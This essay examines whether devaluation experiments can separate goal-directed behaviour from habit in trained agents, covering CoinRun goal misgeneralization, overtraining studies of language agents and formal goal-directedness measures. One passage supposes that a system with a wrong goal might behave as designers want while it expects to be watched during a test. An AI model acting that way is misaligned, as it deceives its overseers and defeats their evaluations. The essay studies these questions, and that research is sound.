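Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents as a way to study compulsive behaviour. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than other people to keep responding for outcomes they know are worthless. Possible explanations include weak goal-directed control and overly strong habits.

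The experimenter uses rewards to train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and the other at length, to give particular responses to particular cues. Suppose that when a green lamp appears, answering "left" earns silver tokens, and when a blue lamp appears, answering "right" earns gold ones. The agent can also answer "wait". After training, the experimenter makes the silver tokens worthless and shows both lamps again without giving any feedback. A goal-directed agent should answer "wait" to the green lamp and "right" to the blue one.

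Schulz and Scheuber suggest two ways to make silver worthless. The experimenter can announce that silver is now worthless, or can silently set its reward to zero in a separate phase. With the silent method, the agent would have to receive silver without answering "left" to the green lamp, just as rats eat the devalued food while the lever is out of the chamber.

If an agent keeps answering "left", the two explanations predict different results in three further tests.

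| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and extended training | The agent ignores devaluation after both | The agent ignores devaluation only after extended training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still ignores devaluation | The agent adjusts to devaluation |

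The last test resembles the experiment in which silencing the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation again. To run it, the experimenter must find a separate pathway in the network that links the lamp directly to the answer. Schulz and Scheuber note that current networks rarely have such distinct parts, so for now this test may be impossible in most language models.

### Could the model be imitating what it has read?

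Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of animals and people that kept responding out of habit. If a prompt mentions thousands of practice trials and then says the outcome is worthless, the model may keep responding because such descriptions usually continue that way, even if it has not formed a habit. It could also stop responding because the statement that the outcome is worthless suggests that the experimenter wants it to stop.

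Schulz and Scheuber found a similar problem in an earlier experiment on anxiety. GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories about traumatic events and fell when a relaxation text followed them. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety or was predicting how anxious people answer questionnaires.

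A proposed control for the devaluation experiment compares the trained agent with a "told copy", which is the same model before training, with the training history described in its prompt. Both go through the same devaluation and test. If the told copy also keeps answering "left", the description alone was enough to produce the result. If it stops while the trained agent continues, training had an effect that the description did not. The experimenter first has to show that the told copy can use such a description in another task, because a small model might lack that ability.

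Even a clear difference between the trained model and the copy that was only told about the training would not be conclusive, since reading a history may affect a model differently from training on it. Reward could also have strengthened a character the model knows from text, such as a stubborn person. To check this, the experimenter can ask a copy without the reward training to play that character and see whether it behaves the same way. Silencing a pathway in the network avoids more of the problem because the prompt stays the same and so can't explain a change in the answers. The experimenter can also run the same experiment on a network that has never learned from text.

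Few researchers have taken such precautions. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text tested whether this kind of imitation could explain the results.

### The closest experiments so far

Schulz and Scheuber write that nobody has run their design, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no published devaluation experiment on a reward-trained language model. Related experiments have tested parts of the design.

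Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task, starting with an empty prompt. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster, gaining 4 percentage points more on average. The difference remained in a second experiment, where both copies trained on the same prewritten answers. The experiments show that the link between answers and rewards can have a lasting effect on a model's weights. They did not test whether the model represented the reward or would stop giving rewarded answers if the reward lost its value.

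*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes rewarding a model without describing the reward in words, so that its behaviour is less likely to be a response to a description. While the model moves through a maze, the experimenter would shift its internal activity in a positive direction after it finds gold and in a negative direction after it finds mould. After a test without these shifts, the experimenter would reverse them, so that gold became bad and mould good. But for a devaluation test, the experimenter would have to pair gold with the negative shift outside the maze, where the model could not practise new moves.

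The closest experiment to a test of overtraining changes an agent's task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained seven language models to copy recorded actions in a simulated household, a set of science experiments and an online shop. They then replaced the task in the prompt with one for which the next recorded action was wrong, and left everything else unchanged. For example, an agent holding a phone beside a drawer might be given the new task of putting two phones in a safe.

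With more training, the agents were more likely to perform the old action anyway. In the household environment, Qwen3-8B did so in 3.5% of responses after 20 training updates and 14.3% after 800. For Ministral-8B, the rate rose from 14% to 55%. It increased in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. A version of Qwen3-4B trained by reward also repeated the old action more often by the end of training. One Qwen3-8B agent, which had been trained to restate its task, correctly wrote that the phones belonged in the safe but then put the phone in the drawer.

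This looks like a habit that grows with practice, but the evidence has two gaps. The experiment changed the agent's task but not the value of any outcome. The score also counts only repetitions of the old action, so an agent that took a different wrong action or gave an unreadable answer would appear to have adjusted. A low score early in training therefore doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the new task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that an agent may consistently fail a test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal.

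Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let the agents ask what they should do. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 99.7% of responses when its recent steps suggested an obvious next action, and in 28.9% when those steps left a choice open. The recent steps might have triggered the action, as a situation triggers a habit, but an agent can also use them to guess its goal. In the online shop, for example, Qwen3.5-Plus noticed that it had no stated task, reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains for a reason, and bought them.

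## Can devaluation tell a wrong goal from a habit in a trained agent?

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from pixels. Collecting the coin ended the level and gave the only reward, which was 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill at the game.

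Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays capable but appears to pursue something other than the reward. However, the agent might have no goal, only a habit of moving right. They moved the coin without changing its value, and they say they do not address whether the network has learned to search for ways to reach a goal.

### What the CoinRun agent might be doing

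The coin, the end wall and the right-hand direction always appeared together in training, so the agent's play there can't show which of them controlled it. Its score in the new levels is also weak evidence, because a randomly placed coin is often on the way to the end. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

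More varied training changes what the agent follows. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. But these agents may have a habit of approaching a coin when they see one, without wanting it.

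At least three descriptions fit the original agent:

- It wants the coin but is misled. It may expect the coin at the end of the level, or fail to recognise a coin that is not beside a wall.
- It wants to reach the end of the level.
- It has a habit of moving right, and the sight of an obstacle triggers a jump.

Langosco and colleagues tested one version of the second description by letting the character pass through the end wall. If the agent's goal were to be at the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. If it has a goal, the goal is probably to get as far right as possible, so from here on "the end of the level" means as far right as possible.

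The three descriptions predict different responses to devaluation.

| The agent | If the coin loses its value | If the end of the level loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and expects it at the end | Stops running right | Keeps running right |
| Wants the end of the level | Keeps running right | Stops running right |
| Has a habit of moving right | Keeps running right | Keeps running right |

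Devaluing only the coin can't distinguish a wrong goal from a habit. An agent whose goal was to reach the end would keep running, just as a habitual agent would, so a researcher might mistake its goal for a habit.

Devaluing the end is harder than devaluing the coin. Reaching the end never earned a reward of its own, so the researcher has no reward to remove and would have to penalize the agent for being there. A small penalty might not stop an agent that wants to reach the end, and a large one could also stop an agent that expects a coin there. The researcher can avoid this problem by devaluing the coin first. If the agent keeps running, it is not running for the coin, and the researcher can then make the penalty as large as necessary.

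### The argument for the test

Suppose neither devaluation changes what the agent does. The argument that it has a habit is then as follows:

1. If the agent runs right in order to reach an outcome, it will run right less once it values that outcome less.
2. The coin and the end of the level are the only outcomes it could be running for.
3. The procedure lowered the value that the agent itself gives to each of them.
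4. The agent runs right as much as before.
5. Therefore, the agent runs right out of habit.

The first premise is close to the definition of a goal-directed action, although it assumes that the agent knows where running leads and can use that knowledge in time. The fourth premise is easy to check because a researcher can run a network thousands of times.

The second premise is less secure. The agent might be running to get away from enemies, or to make the background scroll. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed one. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese. Researchers can't list every possible goal, but they can still test any two that predict different behaviour, as Langosco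 and colleagues did with the permeable wall. They should then conclude only that the agent was not running for any of the outcomes tested, which is a weaker claim than that it has a habit.

### When the agent's goal does not follow the reward

The third premise is the weakest. Illness changes how much a rat wants a food, but the reward for a coin is a number set by the designers, and a trained network may never receive that number. If training has given the agent a goal, changing the number need not change the goal.

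A delivery robot might plan its way to one address, which training has fixed in its weights. It goes round closed roads, takes the lift when the stairs are blocked and recharges before its battery runs out. If the company stopped rewarding deliveries to that address, the robot would keep going there, and so would a robot that had only memorised the route. The planning robot's action is goal-directed because the robot represents its destination and values reaching it, but a devaluation test that changed only the company's reward would class both robots as habitual.

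A version of the consumption test can prevent this mistake. The researcher could put the robot in an unfamiliar place near the address and see whether it finds its way to the address. If it does, the address has probably kept its value, and the original question is still unanswered.

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. A fall in the critic's estimates after devaluation would not show that the outcome had become less valuable to whatever controls the agent's movements, although reading those estimates seems to be an easier check. The critic only helps to train the actor and plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. The two had also learned different things. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall,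 whether or not a coin was visible, while the actor ran through the wall.

The usual precaution of devaluing the outcome separately from the action makes this problem worse. If the researcher repeatedly places the character at the end of the level, where it loses points whatever it does, the critic soon learns to expect the loss. The actor learns almost nothing, because no action is better than any other. If the researcher lets the character move away to avoid the loss, the actor may learn a new response to the sight of the wall, which could be another habit.

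How the researcher changes the outcome's value may also matter. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish between describing a state to a machine, producing it through the consequences of the machine's own actions, and altering the machine's internal activity or weights. They cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people received a shock after seeing a face, watched someone else receive one, or were told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed fear when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to see consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer showed fear. Telling a language model that an outcome is worthless could likewise affect only some of the processes behind its actions.

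The opposite mistake is also possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong goal might behave as its designers want when doing so serves that goal. Such a system could stop pursuing an outcome during a devaluation test because it expected the researchers to be watching, even though it still valued the outcome as much as before.

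### Changing what the goal depends on

A researcher can sometimes make an action pointless without changing the agent's goal. If the delivery robot's goal is for a parcel to reach the address, someone else can deliver the parcel and let the robot see that it has arrived, which is a little like letting a rat eat its fill. A robot with that goal should then stop, while a robot with a memorised route should set off as usual. But a robot whose goal is to visit the address will also set off, so stopping is better evidence of a goal than continuing is of a habit.

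A researcher can also devalue a means without changing the value of the end. Langosco and colleagues came close to doing this in a maze where the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up one key per chest. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so half of the keys in the test were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward.

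The objection about fixed goals does not apply to this result, because the test did not require the value of a chest to change. An agent that wanted only to open chests and understood what keys were for should have left the spare ones. This agent might have wanted keys for their own sake, or the sight of a key might have triggered an approach. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. This looks like a triggered response, but an agent that wanted keys and mistook the pictures for real ones would do the same.

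A third possibility is to change the agent's internal activity. If a researcher could find where a network represents the value of reaching the end, they could lower that value directly, without the network having to learn from a new reward. Bush and colleagues made a similar kind of change when they altered the Sokoban agent's plans. However, it is hard to know whether the activity represents value. If a researcher searches for a change that stops the CoinRun agent running right, the change they find might only switch off the running, rather than lower the value of the end. It would be more convincing as a change in value if it also stopped the agent from using a lift or a tunnel to reach the end, when the researcher had not used either of these to find it.

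Two simpler tests can supplement devaluation. If several things went together in training, changing the setting, such as by moving the coin, can show which one the agent follows, but it can't separate a goal of reaching the end from a habit of moving right. Changing the route so that the agent must first go left can separate them, because an agent with that goal should turn back, while a habit would keep it pressing against the obstacle. This test works even if the agent's goal can't change. But an agent may fail because it never learned to move left, or pass because it has a suitable habit for each obstacle. The standard agent in *CoinRun* stayed stuck in a situation where another agent went back for the coin, which could indicate habit or poor skill at turning back. Of the three methods, only devaluation tests whether the agent's actions depend on the outcome's value.

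### Does a goal predict more than a function does?

A trained network is a mathematical function from inputs to actions, and it extrapolates in some way when run in situations that were not in its training. A sceptic might say that the CoinRun agent is only such a function extrapolating, and that talk of a goal adds nothing.

Attributing a goal to an agent is useful if it helps us predict how several actions will change together. Suppose an agent in a mining game can dig, trade or open crates. Each action produces either a crystal, worth 10, or a piece of iron, worth 4. The researcher then makes crystals worthless, and the agent learns this by handling some crystals while it can't take any of these actions. If the agent acts for the sake of the outcomes, the values of its actions should change as follows.

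| Action | Chance of a crystal | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Trade | 0.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Open a crate | 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The agent preferred digging to trading, and trading to opening crates. That order should now reverse, even though the agent has had no new experience with any of these actions. It should also stop guarding its store of crystals, and stop buying shovels if it uses them only for digging. All these predictions follow from changing one number. None of them follow from describing the agent as a function that extrapolates, unless we also specify how it extrapolates.

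The sceptic can correctly reply that some function of the agent's current situation and past experience fits all these results perfectly. The history now includes a bad experience with crystals, and the function gives different actions for that history. But some such function would also have fit if the agent had carried on digging, or had given up only trading, so the existence of one does not predict what the agent did.

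The sceptic needs a particular function to make a prediction. One candidate is "after a bad experience with a crystal, avoid whatever most often produced crystals". This predicts less digging but not that the agent will come to prefer crates to trading, so an experiment can distinguish it from the goal. If the sceptic instead proposes a function that tracks what each action produces and what each product is worth, and combines the two, the sceptic has described a goal-directed agent in different terms.

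A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) supports part of this answer. It concerns an agent that acts optimally under each of a very large set of changes to its environment. In almost all decision problems that meet the theorem's assumptions, someone who knew how the agent acted under each change could work out the causes of its reward and how they are related. A function that adapts this well must therefore contain the same information as a causal model. But real agents do not act perfectly, and a devaluation test makes only one or two changes. The theorem also does not show that an agent plans with this information.

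Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a measure shows only how well a formal model chosen by the researcher fits the system. They give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching perfectly. They are right that a single score for how goal-directed an agent is depends heavily on the researcher's choices. A devaluation test is less exposed to this objection because it compares two or more named explanations that predict different actions, though it can't show that the researcher has named the right ones.

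### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

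0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If the cheese moves so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these numbers swap. A mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese should now go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent wants something for its own sake. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts, it cared about being in a particular place. This is the same idea as devaluing a means, and could in principle show whether the CoinRun agent wants the end of the level or only expects a coin there.

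The difficulty is again that the agent has to find out about the change. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most reinforcement learners, since the training process adapts but a policy with fixed weights does not. If researchers moved the coin and resumed training, the CoinRun agent would learn to go to the coin, so this test would identify the coin as the goal of the whole training process. It would not show what goal the trained agent was pursuing before training resumed.

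MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The assumed agent does not have to be perfect. It chooses action *a* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *a* in *s*)

where β is higher for agents that pursue the goal more reliably. The score is the average of

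log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)

using the β that predicts best. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

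This score can't separate goals from habits without a further experiment. A mouse that plans its way to the cheese and one with a stored response for each cheese position both score 0.69 if they always reach the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a target only through an intermediate result, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the target. In training, the CoinRun agent could get the coin only by reaching the end of the level, so even an agent whose goal was the coin would appear at least as goal-directed towards the end of the level.

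Langosco and colleagues used a related method on a small grid, comparing how well a set of possible goals and a set of possible fixed policies predicted an agent's path. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to the goal's former location, but only 0.07 to one that had memorised a single path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. However, an agent that stored the right move for every square would take the same paths as a planner. The method therefore detects whether an agent is competent at reaching some location, and an agent could be competent in this way through either a wrong goal or a good set of habits.

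MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure to behaviour after an intervention, and a devaluation would be a natural choice. Suppose an agent can go to the end of the level or to a side room, and goes to the end 90% of the time. The researcher then makes the end worse than the side room. An agent that adjusts might now go to the side room 90% of the time, while one with a habit would still go to the end 90% of the time. Under the new values, both score 0.37, because the basic measure scores reliably choosing the worse option as highly as reliably choosing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that makes the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, which would distinguish these two agents. It would still misclassify an agent whose own goal had not changed to match the researcher's new values.

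*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a different problem, which is that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability. It compares a language model's performance with what the model could achieve by fully using its abilities, which the researchers measure separately. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. For example, if random choices would earn 10 points, the model's abilities should allow 60 and it earns 35, its score is (35 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.5. This could help to interpret a failed devaluation test, because an agent may keep pursuing the old outcome if it can't reach any other. But the score measures performance on a task that the researchers set, and a model with habits that suit the task could also score 1.

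Philosophers have also asked where goals come from. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system has goals if it learned its behaviour through a process that takes account of how its actions affect later situations and rewards. A reinforcement learner can learn to accept a small reward now in order to reach a place with larger ones. An image classifier trained on correct answers can't learn to do this, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. On this account, unlike that of Kenton and colleagues, a reinforcement learner keeps its goals after its weights are fixed. The account also implies that a network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's actions from examples has no goals, even if it behaves identically.

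No devaluation test could confirm that last distinction, because two networks with identical weights and identical experience will respond identically, however each was trained. Butlin does not claim that a test could, and says that this account of goals is not meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. On this account, the CoinRun agent has a goal even if it runs right purely from habit, because it learned to run right from the rewards that followed. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) is closer to the question that devaluation tests address, arguing that reinforcement learners which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons. This is a more demanding kind of agency than the minimal kind that reinforcement learners in general have, and the CoinRun agent would have it only if it looked ahead to where running right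 would take it.
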